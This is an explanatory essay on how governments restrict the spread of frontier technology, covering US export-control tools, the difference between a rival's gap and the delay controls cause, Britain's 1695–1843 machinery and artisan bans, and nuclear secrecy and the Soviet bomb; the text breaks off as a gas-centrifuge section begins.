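# Export controls and informal pressure as ways of keeping frontier technology in one country, and their record

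## How governments restrict a technology, and how delay is measured

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence. States have used such rules to conserve scarce supplies, to punish other governments, and to keep advanced technology from rivals. *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* (Ford, 2020) traces this last use back to Chinese attempts to keep crossbow triggers from frontier peoples and to the Byzantine Empire's guarding of the recipe for Greek fire.

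Most of the legal vocabulary in use today is American. Congress set up its first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and the present system rests on a 2018 statute. Much of that system concerns dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the dual-use controls.

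Governments also restrict technology outside export law, through private requests and threats and by cooperating with a field's leading companies. A rival may lag for reasons unrelated to any restriction, so judging the record requires a way to separate the effect of the controls from the rest of the lag.

### What a government can withhold, and the legal tools

Finished machines are the easiest thing to stop at a border, but knowing how to build them is often more useful to a rival. The main targets, and the tools used to restrict each, are roughly as follows.

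| What the government withholds | Example | Main legal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Equipment for making chips | Export licences, foreign direct product rule |
| Materials | Nuclear fuel, special alloys | Export licences |
| Designs | Blueprints, source code | Export licences, deemed-export rules, secrecy orders |
| Data | Unpublished research results | Review before publication, export licences |
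| Skilled people | Engineers who can run a production line | Deemed-export rules, limits on working for foreign firms |
| Access | Use of a chip or an AI model over a network, without possessing it | Licence conditions, is-informed letters |

**Licences.** BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number, and an exporter checks the item against its destination, buyer and intended use. Nearly all goods of American origin fall under the regulations even if they are not listed, and BIS can refuse a licence for an unlisted product bound for a weapons programme. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review applications, and disputes can go up to the president.

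Licensing works badly when the buyer can get a comparable item elsewhere. US rules therefore include a test of "foreign availability", which considers whether a non-American source can supply enough of the item to make the control ineffective. For the same reason, the US government tries to coordinate controls with allies, as it did in the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) describes Congress pressing for such coordination since the 1940s, to make controls more effective and less costly.

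A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. *Deemed Export*, a staff guide from the US national laboratory SLAC, lists examples such as letting someone read plans, discussing the technology, and giving hands-on training with controlled equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS reviewed 1,320 deemed-export licences in 2019, about 4 per cent of all licences submitted to it. About 44 per cent of the deemed-export licences concerned Chinese nationals.

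**Lists of named firms.** Some controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List, which BIS first published in 1997, names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) describe the usual policy for reviewing licence applications as "a presumption of denial", although terms vary by organisation. The list was created to stop exports being diverted to weapons of mass destruction, but the grounds for listing now include any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a firm is involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

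**Is-informed letters.** BIS can also tell a single company by letter that particular exports now need a licence, without publishing a rule. The letter binds the company, and breaching it carries the same penalties as breaching any other licence requirement. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes these letters as often preceding public restrictions, and as the most likely legal form of the June 2026 order that led the AI company Anthropic to shut off two of its models.

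The **foreign direct product rule**, which dates from 1959, extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. *Out of Control*, a legal comment on the rule's growth, divides it into three tests: what the product is, what technology went into making it or the factory, and where or to whom it is going. In older versions, all three tests limited the rule's reach. Since 2020, the version for certain firms on the Entity List has had no product test, so it can cover almost any product if controlled technology was used at some stage in making it or the factory.

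Several steps can separate a controlled technology from a product the rule covers, as in the case of Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland. Seagate legally sent machines to its factories in Singapore, which used them to coat the surfaces of hard disks. The disks were ordinary goods under no specific control. But controlled technology had gone into making the machines, so Seagate broke the rule when it sold the disks to Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications firm on the Entity List.

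**Investment screening.** A rival that cannot buy a design may be able to buy the company that owns it and gain its staff as well. Inbound screening lets a government review and block such purchases. Outbound screening restricts domestic investment in foreign companies, because investors often bring contacts and managerial skill as well as money. The US defence act for 2026 put an outbound regime into law and, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, added hypersonic and quantum technologies to its scope.

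**Secrecy orders and review before publication.** A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose an invention, typically one that officials have found in a patent application. Review before publication happens earlier, when researchers submit a manuscript to a government office, which may request cuts or, where it has the legal power, require them. Both tools restrict people at home, most of whom do not intend to export anything, so they conflict with academic freedom more directly than requiring a licence to export a machine does.

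### Informal pressure and cooperation

Informal pressure means a government's private requests, warnings or threats to firms, scientists or allies, made without using a formal legal power. American writers often call it jawboning. Hoover Institution testimony to a US Senate committee (2025) cites a definition of the term: to persuade or pressure "by the force of one's position of authority". Most of the literature on jawboning concerns speech and the media, but the same methods apply to technology.

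In practice, a request can be hard to tell apart from an order. BIS (2024), guidance for companies and universities, describes a series of messages, from mildest to strictest. The first is a letter that names foreign parties who may be passing goods to Russia and asks the recipient to look closely at them. A "Project Guardian" request asks the firm to refuse or suspend a particular kind of order and to call the local enforcement office. A "red flag" letter warns that a customer has probably already broken the rules. Only the last, the is-informed letter, creates a new licence requirement.

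Governments can also restrict a technology by cooperating with leading firms. Companies often know more than officials about a sensitive technology, and sometimes they control it, so Deeks (2021) considers them essential partners in security work. A firm that agrees to screen its customers, or to let officials test a product before release, can restrict access in ways no customs officer could. The firm may not feel free to decline. The Next Web (2026) described the US government's pre-release reviews of advanced AI models, which an executive order set up in June 2026, as "voluntary, at least in name".

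Informal pressure appeals to governments partly because it is fast. Officials can send a letter or make a call while a published rule is still being drafted, as BIS did in 2022 when it wrote to chip companies ahead of its October restrictions on China (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says*, 2023). Informal pressure is also easier to deny. *The JAWBONE Act* (Calvert, 2026) locates it in unseen emails, private telephone calls and closed meetings, where there is no text for a court or an opposition party to attack. It requires no new law either, since officials can draw on the soft powers of their office even where they cannot legislate, for instance by appealing to the civic duty of editors who hold security secrets (Lakier, 2026). With allies the method has no clear boundary, because jawboning in foreign policy is often indistinguishable from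 diplomacy, as the Cato Institute's *Jawboning against Speech* observes.

Firms comply partly because the official making the request usually holds other powers over them. A company may need licences next year, or hope for government contracts. BIS says openly that cooperating with a Project Guardian request counts in a company's favour in any later enforcement case, even one about unrelated conduct, while shipping goods despite an unresolved warning counts against it. Some managers also agree with the government, or would rather not be seen helping a foreign military. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Securitized political economy, investment regulation and business influence in a geoeconomic era*, finds it puzzling that there has been so little effective lobbying against security limits on cross-border business, which big exporters might be expected to oppose. A recurring complaint is that a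 private letter restrains the company that receives it but may leave a competitor free to take the sale.

The public record of these restrictions is patchy. The US government does not publish is-informed letters, and much of the discussion behind export policy is classified. Lawsuits would force documents into the open, but *Ruling by bullying*, a study of regulatory threats, finds that American courts have tested such pressure only when a firm resisted or an injured third party sued, and both are rare. The record may get thinner. In August 2026, Semafor's *Tech companies mum on Trump executive privilege memo* reported a Justice Department memo arguing that executive privilege, the president's claim to keep communications confidential, covers contacts with private advisers about official decisions. A historian who counts only published rules will therefore undercount the restrictions, and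 may credit a rule with an effect that informal pressure had already produced.

### Four goals that are easy to confuse

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that export controls aim "to reduce the military strength of another country sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength (quoted by Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*). By this standard, a control that hurts the rival a little and the home industry a lot fails, even if it works as intended.

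"Reducing strength" can mean several things, however, and a policy may achieve one while missing another:

- **Denial:** the rival never gets the technology.
- **Delay:** the rival gets it, but later than it otherwise would have.
- **Raising the rival's costs:** the rival may get it on the same date, after paying smugglers or duplicating years of research.
- **Keeping a fixed lead:** the rival advances but stays a set distance behind.

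Raising a rival's costs does not automatically benefit the other side. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, an essay on military competition, argues that relations between rivals hardly ever come close to a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss equals the other's gain.

The goal of keeping a fixed lead has shaped American policy for decades. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, an essay by John Krige and Mario Daniels in Issues in Science and Technology, dates its adoption as the main goal of the US system to the 1970s, with a target of at least one technological generation. Such a policy allows exports of older equipment and needs constant revision, because the permitted level has to rise as the leader advances. Ford, speaking as a State Department official in 2020, wanted to make the lead grow by slowing China's military-technological progress to a rate below America's.

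### The gap and the delay

Whatever a government's goal, measuring how much time it gained requires two quantities that public debate tends to treat as one.

gap = rival's date − leader's date

delay = rival's date with controls − rival's date without controls

In a hypothetical case, the leading country builds a new kind of engine in 2000 and restricts its export, and a rival builds a comparable engine in 2008. Without the restrictions, the rival would have built it in 2005. The gap between the two countries is eight years, but the restrictions caused only three years of delay. A minister who credits the controls with the whole gap overstates their effect by five years, a lead the country would have had anyway.

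If the rival would have arrived in 2008 anyway, the gap is still eight years but the delay is zero. The two observed dates alone cannot distinguish this case from the first.

Delay can also be negative. Suppose the rival had been content to import engines, but the restrictions frightened its government into funding a domestic programme, which succeeds in 2004. Without the controls, the rival would have had its own engine in 2005, so the delay is 2004 minus 2005, or minus one year. The rival is still four years behind, which could easily be mistaken for a success. The sign may also change over time. Cutting off supplies can set a rival back three years on the current generation of a technology but save it time on the next by creating a protected home market for its own suppliers.

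Both quantities depend on what counts as having the technology. A country may build a laboratory prototype, produce thousands of units in a factory or smuggle in a shipment, and these milestones are sometimes a decade apart. Comparing the date of the leader's first prototype with the date of the rival's first mass production is therefore worthless. If the rival still doesn't have the technology, the gap so far is only a minimum.

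### Why delay is hard to measure

Historians can usually find the two dates that define the gap, but measuring the delay also requires estimating when the rival would have had the technology without controls, which is the 2005 date in the example above. The estimate can come from the rival's plans before the controls, its progress in a similar technology that stayed uncontrolled, or the experience of a comparable country that could still buy the technology. Each method relies on an assumption, and small errors matter. If the true date without controls was 2007 instead of 2005, the delay shrinks from three years to one.

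A rival's own problems can also put it behind. In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight to nine years behind the American one, but it judged export controls only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on Soviet production and management, as Merton reports. The Congressional Research Service attributes the collapse of the Soviet Union partly to the success of American export controls, but it mentions this only in passing and gives no evidence, so the CIA's judgement deserves more weight on chips. Still, the two causes may be hard to separate, because a badly run industry is less able to replace what it cannot buy. The same embargo might delay it by five years and a well-run competitor by one.

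The choice of cases can also distort the record. People tend to remember dramatic episodes, such as a smuggling scandal or a rival's first successful test. A rival that gave up quietly leaves no date to record, and a sale that a firm dropped after a phone call may leave no paper, so famous cases can make controls look weaker than they were. Controls can also look stronger than they were when officials publicise seizures but say little about the shipments that got through, or when a country that never seriously tried to acquire the technology is counted as one that the controls held back. A fairer sample would start with everything a government restricted in a given year and follow each item forward, whether or not anything memorable happened to it.

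## Britain's bans on exporting machines and skilled workers, 1695 to 1843

From 1695 to 1843 Britain banned the export of valuable machinery, and for about a century it also tried to stop skilled workers from emigrating. It had earlier gained from attracting skilled workers from abroad. *Economic Independence*, an essay on early technology transfer, describes how European monarchs granted monopolies to foreign artisans who agreed to immigrate, and how England used these "import patents" extensively to start new trades.

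### What the laws forbade

The first law, in 1695, banned the export of machines for knitting stockings. According to its preamble, as read out in a later parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard, the ban was needed because some machines had already gone abroad and foreigners were using them to make goods that had previously come only from England.

The historian David Jeremy (1973), in *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, counts ten major laws against exporting machines or skilled workers up to 1799. A 1718 act dealt with artisans who left the country. In 1749 Parliament made it a crime to entice workers in any British or Irish manufacturing trade to go abroad, and banned the export of tools for making woollen and silk goods. Statutes of the 1770s and 1780s extended the ban to machines for the cotton, iron and steel trades, along with their parts, models and plans.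 An act of 1786 added equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather goods. The last of the ten, in 1799, made it an offence to entice coal miners abroad.

In October 1791 The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, published a summary of these laws as a public warning. The main penalties it listed were heavy.

| Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Enticing an artisan abroad | £500 per artisan and a year in prison |
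| Doing so again | £1,000 per artisan and two years in prison |
| Loading banned tools for export | Loss of the tools and £200 |
| Knowingly allowing them aboard, as a ship's captain | £100 |
| Knowingly clearing them for export, as a customs officer | £100 and loss of office |
| Staying abroad as an artisan after an official warning to return | Loss of property, inheritance rights and the Crown's protection |

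Anyone who sued an exporter of banned tools kept half the fine, which gave competitors and neighbours a reason to inform. A magistrate could have an artisan arrested on a sworn complaint that he was preparing to leave the country.

The bans had gaps from the start. The 1749 ban on recruiting skilled workers covered only countries outside the Crown's dominions, so recruiting a weaver for the American colonies stayed legal. Parliament also allowed the export of some of the wire brushes used to prepare wool for spinning, because it wanted to reduce unemployment.

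### Enforcement and smuggling

Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, reconstructed how officials applied the laws from 1780 onwards. He used Privy Council papers, the letters and minutes of the Board of Trade, its "machinery books" for 1825 to 1843, and customs records of seizures. The Board of Trade coordinated much of the work, while customs officers watched the ports. Jeremy concluded that the policy became steadily harder to enforce, despite the officials' great ingenuity.

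Skilled workers were especially hard to stop from leaving. William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade in 1824, said that the emigration law had produced only perjury, since anyone willing to swear falsely at the customs house could leave (Hansard's *Artizans Machinery Combination Laws*). One emigrant, Samuel Mearbeck, wrote to his mother from Boston in 1817 that American customs officers had asked whether he took a false oath to get his cutlery tools out of England. He answered with a line by the satirist Samuel Butler that blames whoever demands an oath.

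Exporters could evade the ban on machines by taking them apart and sending the pieces separately. The law required customs officers to auction any piece they seized, but a single piece was of little use to anyone except its owner. According to William Gladstone, President of the Board of Trade in 1843, the owner could buy it back for a nominal sum and then export it. Exporters also got machines out under false labels. One boasted of sending out 500 spiral cutters, used to finish woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", which are farm tools.

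*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a reader's notes on Jeremy's article, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. By 1841 smuggling had established premiums, which a machine makers' pamphlet quoted in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery* put at 40 to 50 per cent for bulky machines and 10 to 25 per cent for small ones. Smuggling the equipment for a whole cotton mill added about 25 per cent to the cost.

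The machine makers wanted the ban repealed, so they had a strong reason to make smuggling sound routine. But their figures also suggest that the ban had some effect. If a foreign mill owner had to pay a quarter more than a British competitor for the same equipment, the ban worked rather like an export tax, except that the extra money went to smugglers.

### How the technology reached America and the Continent

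Joseph Hague sailed from Liverpool in May 1774 and by the following year had built a spinning jenny in Philadelphia, about five years after James Hargreaves patented the machine in England. The jenny was a simple hand-operated device that let one person spin many threads at once. Pennsylvania was still a British colony, so the ban on recruiting artisans for foreign countries did not apply.

Hague was less successful with the spinning mule, a newer and more complicated machine. Someone shipped one to Philadelphia in 1783, about four years after its invention, but Hague could not put it together. Jeremy takes this as evidence that a machine was at first of little use without a mechanic who already understood it. Once a country had its own experienced mechanics, they could learn about later improvements from models and drawings.

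After independence, Americans sought skilled British workers. Pennsylvania awarded £100 to an artisan named John Hague in October 1788, and Samuel Slater read about the award in a Derbyshire newspaper. Slater had learned cotton spinning on Richard Arkwright's machines, including the "water frame", which used a water wheel to drive many spindles. He emigrated to New York and went on to Rhode Island, where he built machines of the same type for the merchant Moses Brown. He used knowledge he had gained at work, which a customs search for tools or plans could not detect.

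Arkwright's water frame dates from 1769, nineteen years before the award that drew Slater to America. In June 1790 another immigrant, William Pollard, petitioned for an American patent on a modified water frame. The United States was therefore about two decades behind Britain in water-powered spinning.

Some machines reached the Continent sooner. According to dates compiled by the economic historian Gregory Clark and used in Rosenbloom's *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (2025), the jenny reached the Continent four years after its introduction in Britain, the water frame after ten years and the mule after twenty. James Watt's steam engine arrived three years after its patent. Rosenbloom calls the British laws "largely ineffective" and says that most new British technologies reached their first foreign user in under a decade. Clark's dates fit that claim better for steam engines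 than for spinning, where two of the three main machines took ten years or more.

It is unclear how much the laws delayed the spread of British spinning machines to America. The jenny reached Philadelphia in about five years, at a time when artisans could legally move there. The water frame took about twenty years, most of them after the colonies had broken away. The laws may not explain the whole difference, because a jenny fitted in a cottage, while a water frame needed a mill, a river and a good deal of capital, and a war had interrupted trade in between. Rosenbloom argues that getting the information was often easier than making the machines profitable in a country short of skilled labour and money.

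Private secrecy also slowed the spread of cotton technology. Many British mill owners surrounded their factories with high walls and turned strangers away, and workers avoided training foreigners for fear of lowering their own wages. Jeremy, in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*, considers secretiveness the greatest barrier. Mill owners would have kept their secrets without any act of Parliament, so the laws did not cause this part of the delay. They may still have added a few years to the American wait for water-powered spinning.

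### The half-repeal of 1824 and the end of the ban

In 1824 a committee of the House of Commons reported that it was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to stop artisans who were determined to leave. It also found that the law was keeping some artisans abroad who wanted to come home but feared prosecution (Hansard). Parliament repealed the emigration laws that year but kept the ban on exporting machines, which the committee wanted to study further.

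A mechanic could now legally go to France and build a machine that he could not legally send there, which accounts for much of the contradiction that Jeremy describes. The Board of Trade began to license some exports, and in 1826 Huskisson set the rule that heavy machines containing a lot of raw material could be exported but ingenious modern ones should not be. According to the MP Emerson Tennent, officials in practice passed any machine driven by a screw of one and a half inches in diameter, however advanced it was. Customs officers had already testified that they struggled to tell banned machines from permitted ones (Hansard).

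The law classed planing machines and precise iron-shaping lathes as "tools", so exporters could ship them freely, even though foreign workshops could use them to make the machines that were banned from export. According to the notes on Jeremy's article, British policy did not keep up as the technology moved from individual artisans towards machine tools.

Charles Babbage, the mathematician who designed early computing machines, attacked the ban in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his book on manufacturing from the early 1830s. He thought it sacrificed Britain's machine makers for the "imagined benefit" of the British manufacturers who used their machines. The machine makers were more skilled and better paid, and he expected their numbers to grow greatly if exports were free.

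Babbage also doubted that the manufacturers needed protection, because he expected Britain's lead to last without export controls. Even if a foreign rival took only two or three years to copy an improvement, he argued, the British inventor would by then have recovered so much of his outlay that he could cut his prices below anything the rival could match. Machine makers also sold to nearby customers first, and usually charged foreigners 5 to 25 per cent more. The rival would still lack the organisation of a well-run British factory.

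The manufacturers reasonably replied that they paid more for labour than their continental competitors, partly because British law kept food expensive, and that better machinery helped make up for this. They also pointed to Scotland, which had bought its first cotton machinery from Lancashire and soon learned to make its own.

By the 1840s the argument had shifted from whether the ban was wise to whether it still did anything. Gladstone, moving repeal in August 1843, offered a calculation. A machine built abroad cost 20 to 30 per cent more than the same machine in England. If foreigners could buy legally from England, carriage and import duty would add 20 to 25 per cent, so they would save only 5 to 10 per cent. Opponents of repeal had themselves put machinery at no more than 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods. The ban therefore raised a foreign rival's costs by

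5 to 10 per cent × 5 per cent = 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

Gladstone was arguing a case, and his figures don't account for any difference in quality. Tennent, who was undecided, had given a comparison in 1841 that was less favourable to that case. A new linen-spinning mill cost about £8 per spindle in Ghent, against £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. Still, by then the ban was at most making machinery more expensive for rivals.

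The ban may also have created new rivals. Belgian exports of machinery rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838, although Gladstone admitted that 1838 was an unusually speculative year. He also reported that the ban had just led an Italian buyer who wanted English machines to order from Belgium instead. The stronger evidence comes from cases where Britain had relaxed the ban. A group of English machine makers told Gladstone that Zurich had given up making cotton machinery once English exports were allowed in, and Belgian makers complained that English firms were displacing them. The English makers had an interest in saying this, but the Belgians had less reason to support their case.

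Two opponents of repeal, the MP Charles Hindley and Earl Stanhope, argued that the ban could be enforced. They proposed that machine makers give officials lists of what they built or whom they supplied, so that the government need not rely on searches at the docks. The long record of smuggling shows that border checks failed, but it is weaker evidence against a system of this kind. Parliament had lost interest, and in August 1843 it repealed the remaining ban through a clause in a customs bill (Hansard).

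### The Napoleonic blockade and French cotton spinning

Much of the evidence that the ban had spurred foreign competitors came from people who wanted it repealed. Juhász (2014), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, tests a related idea with better data from a different episode. She studies what happened to French cotton spinning when Napoleon tried to shut British goods out of Europe during the wars of 1803 to 1815.

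British goods still got past the blockade, but more easily in the south than in the north. Exports to northern Europe fell to about a fifth of their peak, while exports to southern Europe tripled as traders rerouted their cargoes. The cost of getting British goods to France therefore rose sharply in the north and far less in the south. Juhász used shipping reports from Lloyd's List, a London newspaper, to trace how trade routes shifted. She then compared the growth of mechanised spinning capacity across French regions with the increase in each region's effective distance from London.

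Regions that gained more protection expanded their spinning capacity more. Compared with a region at the 25th percentile of the increase in trade costs, one at the 75th was predicted to gain extra capacity about equal to the average region's total at the end of the blockade. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no comparable new technology, showed no similar effect. That makes it less likely that northern France was simply industrialising faster in general. Regions with more spinning capacity at the end of the wars still produced more in 1840. The published version, *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018), finds higher industrial output per head in those regions up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

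Juhász's result is good evidence that being cut off from a leader's products can help a follower build its own industry, an effect economists have since looked for among Chinese firms. But the blockade kept out British yarn and cloth, which competed with French mills, while the machinery ban withheld equipment those mills wanted to buy. The ban sheltered foreign machine makers from British competition and made foreign spinners pay more for their machines. The result therefore lends some support to Gladstone's story about Belgian workshops, but it does not show that the machinery ban helped French spinning.

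Britain's ban may have slowed the modernisation of French cotton spinning. *The Napoleonic blockade & the infant industry argument*, a critique by the pseudonymous economic historian Pseudoerasmus, notes that French output per worker in cotton spinning was only about 40 per cent of the British level in the late 1850s. Britain's restrictions on machinery and expertise are one possible cause, which Juhász also raises. Pseudoerasmus doubts it, because the ban was probably porous and because New England, which faced the same restrictions, adopted some advanced machines before Lancashire did. He puts more weight on France's own ban on British textiles, which lasted until 1860 and spared French mills the pressure to modernise. The timing supports his view, since French spinners were still far behind some fifteen years after Britain lifted its ban. The ban could still have caused a smaller delay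 before 1843, when French buyers had to pay smugglers' prices for the best English machines.

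## Secrecy, law and supplier agreements on nuclear technology from 1939

British mill owners had kept strangers out of their factories without any law requiring it. In 1939 a few physicists likewise tried to keep research on nuclear fission (the splitting of uranium atoms) secret before any government had a policy on it. Their task was harder in one respect, because unlike the mill owners, who profited from secrecy, scientists made their reputations by publishing first.

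### The attempt to withhold fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists found the proposal alien, and some suspected that Szilard wanted the patents for the money.

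The discovery of fission in December 1938 made secrecy an urgent question. A chain reaction in uranium would work only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split further atoms. Leo Szilard, by then in New York, suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a bomb might be possible and that a cable proposing secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission work but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot-Curie's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

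The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back, and he reluctantly asked the journal to delay them. Under a plan telegraphed to Paris at the end of the month, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would postpone printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

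The plan nearly worked, and only the French had yet to agree. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping. Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

Joliot-Curie's team first cabled that the plan to delay publication was very reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard explained that the report concerned a harmless side effect of fission. The final answer from Paris was "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

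*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, reproduced by Atomic Archive, attributes Joliot-Curie's refusal to join the secrecy pact to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who drew on private papers and interviews, gives a longer and more convincing list of reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. His team feared losing credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power, and they doubted that everyone else would keep to the pact. As far as they knew, its only backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also thought a bomb was many years away, and that manuscripts passing among four countries would reach Germany anyway.

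On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Their figure of three to four was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Fission was already public knowledge, so secrecy could only have delayed these warnings. The delay might have lasted more than a few weeks, because the experiment needed rare equipment and only the Columbia group was doing a similar one.

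### The American review committee of 1940

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard and Albert Einstein had prompted the US government to set up a uranium committee, but it did very little. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

After withholding his own paper on nuclear reactors, Szilard asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in one. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, eventually asked him to comply. Later in 1940 German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly ruled carbon out, and turned to a much scarcer material that they never got enough of. This is the best evidence that the secrecy slowed anyone down, since a correct published American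 figure would have given the Germans reason to check theirs. Nobody can tell how far they would have got with carbon.

In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, who had not realised that it revealed an important step towards a new bomb material. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. The episode strengthened the case for censorship that Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had been making at the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send fission papers to his committee before publication. The committee cleared harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit, which answered one of the French objections.

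Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, although it had no legal power. Physicists complied voluntarily, as American cryptographers would with a similar review some forty years later. The fall of France had made physicists more willing to accept secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier.

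In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that foreign journals no longer carried papers on nuclear topics. According to a biographical note by Scientific Russia, a science news site, he concluded from this that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's letter. Soviet spies reported the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*. Stalin approved a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after scientists and intelligence officers pressed for one, according to an archivist's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led it. The silence in the journals probably reinforced a decision that Stalin would have made anyway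 because of the spies' reports.

### The wartime monopoly and the 1946 Act

In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill committed to pool American and British work on the atomic bomb and to tell no third country about it without each other's consent. The following year the two governments set up a joint trust to buy uranium ore, chiefly from the Belgian Congo, which had the richest known deposits. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, hoped to secure so much of the world's ore that no rival could get enough.

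The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 gave the secrecy a permanent legal basis. It created a category of "restricted data", covering nearly everything about making nuclear weapons and their materials, and made unauthorised disclosure a serious crime. Information fell into this category whoever produced it, even if no official had classified it. The act also stopped the exchange of such information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised Britain at Quebec.

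Two smaller allies, the Netherlands and Norway, were no more successful when they asked Washington for classified nuclear information in 1946, as a study by Kleemans describes. They went on to build a joint reactor in 1951.

### How long the Soviet Union took

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb varied widely. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years, largely because he thought it lacked uranium and the industry to process it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science for the government, had advised in September 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949 the CIA judged mid-1953 the most likely date. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

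Spying partly explains how quickly the Soviet Union built its bomb. In October 1944 the Soviet security commissariat told Stalin's police chief, Lavrenty Beria, that it was still collecting information on foreign uranium work (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944). The physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied a detailed description of the American bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The historian David Holloway (*Stalin and the Bomb*, 1994) thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On that estimate, the failure to keep the design secret shortened the American monopoly by two or three years.

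Uranium was a bottleneck at first, so Groves's programme to buy it up made sense, but it failed because the Soviet Union found other sources. Soviet troops captured a large stock in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov reportedly believed had saved about a year, and the Soviet Union then took over mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Stalin was willing to mine poor deposits regardless of expense and to use forced labour, which a forecast based on rich commercial ore did not allow for.

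The timing of the Soviet effort probably mattered more than either. The programme remained small until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to give it priority over other uses of the country's resources. The Soviet Union then took four years to build a bomb, about as long as the United States had taken once it began in earnest. Some of the gap between the two countries therefore came from Stalin's late decision, which American controls did not cause.

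### Britain, the ally that Washington refused

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test and three years after the Soviet one. Some of its scientists had helped design the American weapon, which gave it a great advantage over most other countries that followed. But it had to build its own reactors and plants with a war-damaged economy, and its engineers had seen much less of how the Americans made the bomb's materials than of how they assembled it.

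American help would almost certainly have given Britain the bomb sooner, but how much sooner is uncertain, because a shortage of money and engineers would have slowed the British programme even with American plans. Refusing to help gained the United States little, since Britain was never going to use the bomb against it. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb as well, the United States agreed to share weapon designs again.

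### How the gas centrifuge became secret

The plants that enriched uranium for the American bomb were enormous and expensive. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that do the same job, are smaller, use far less electricity and are much easier to hide. The wartime American project dropped them because its trial models kept breaking down.

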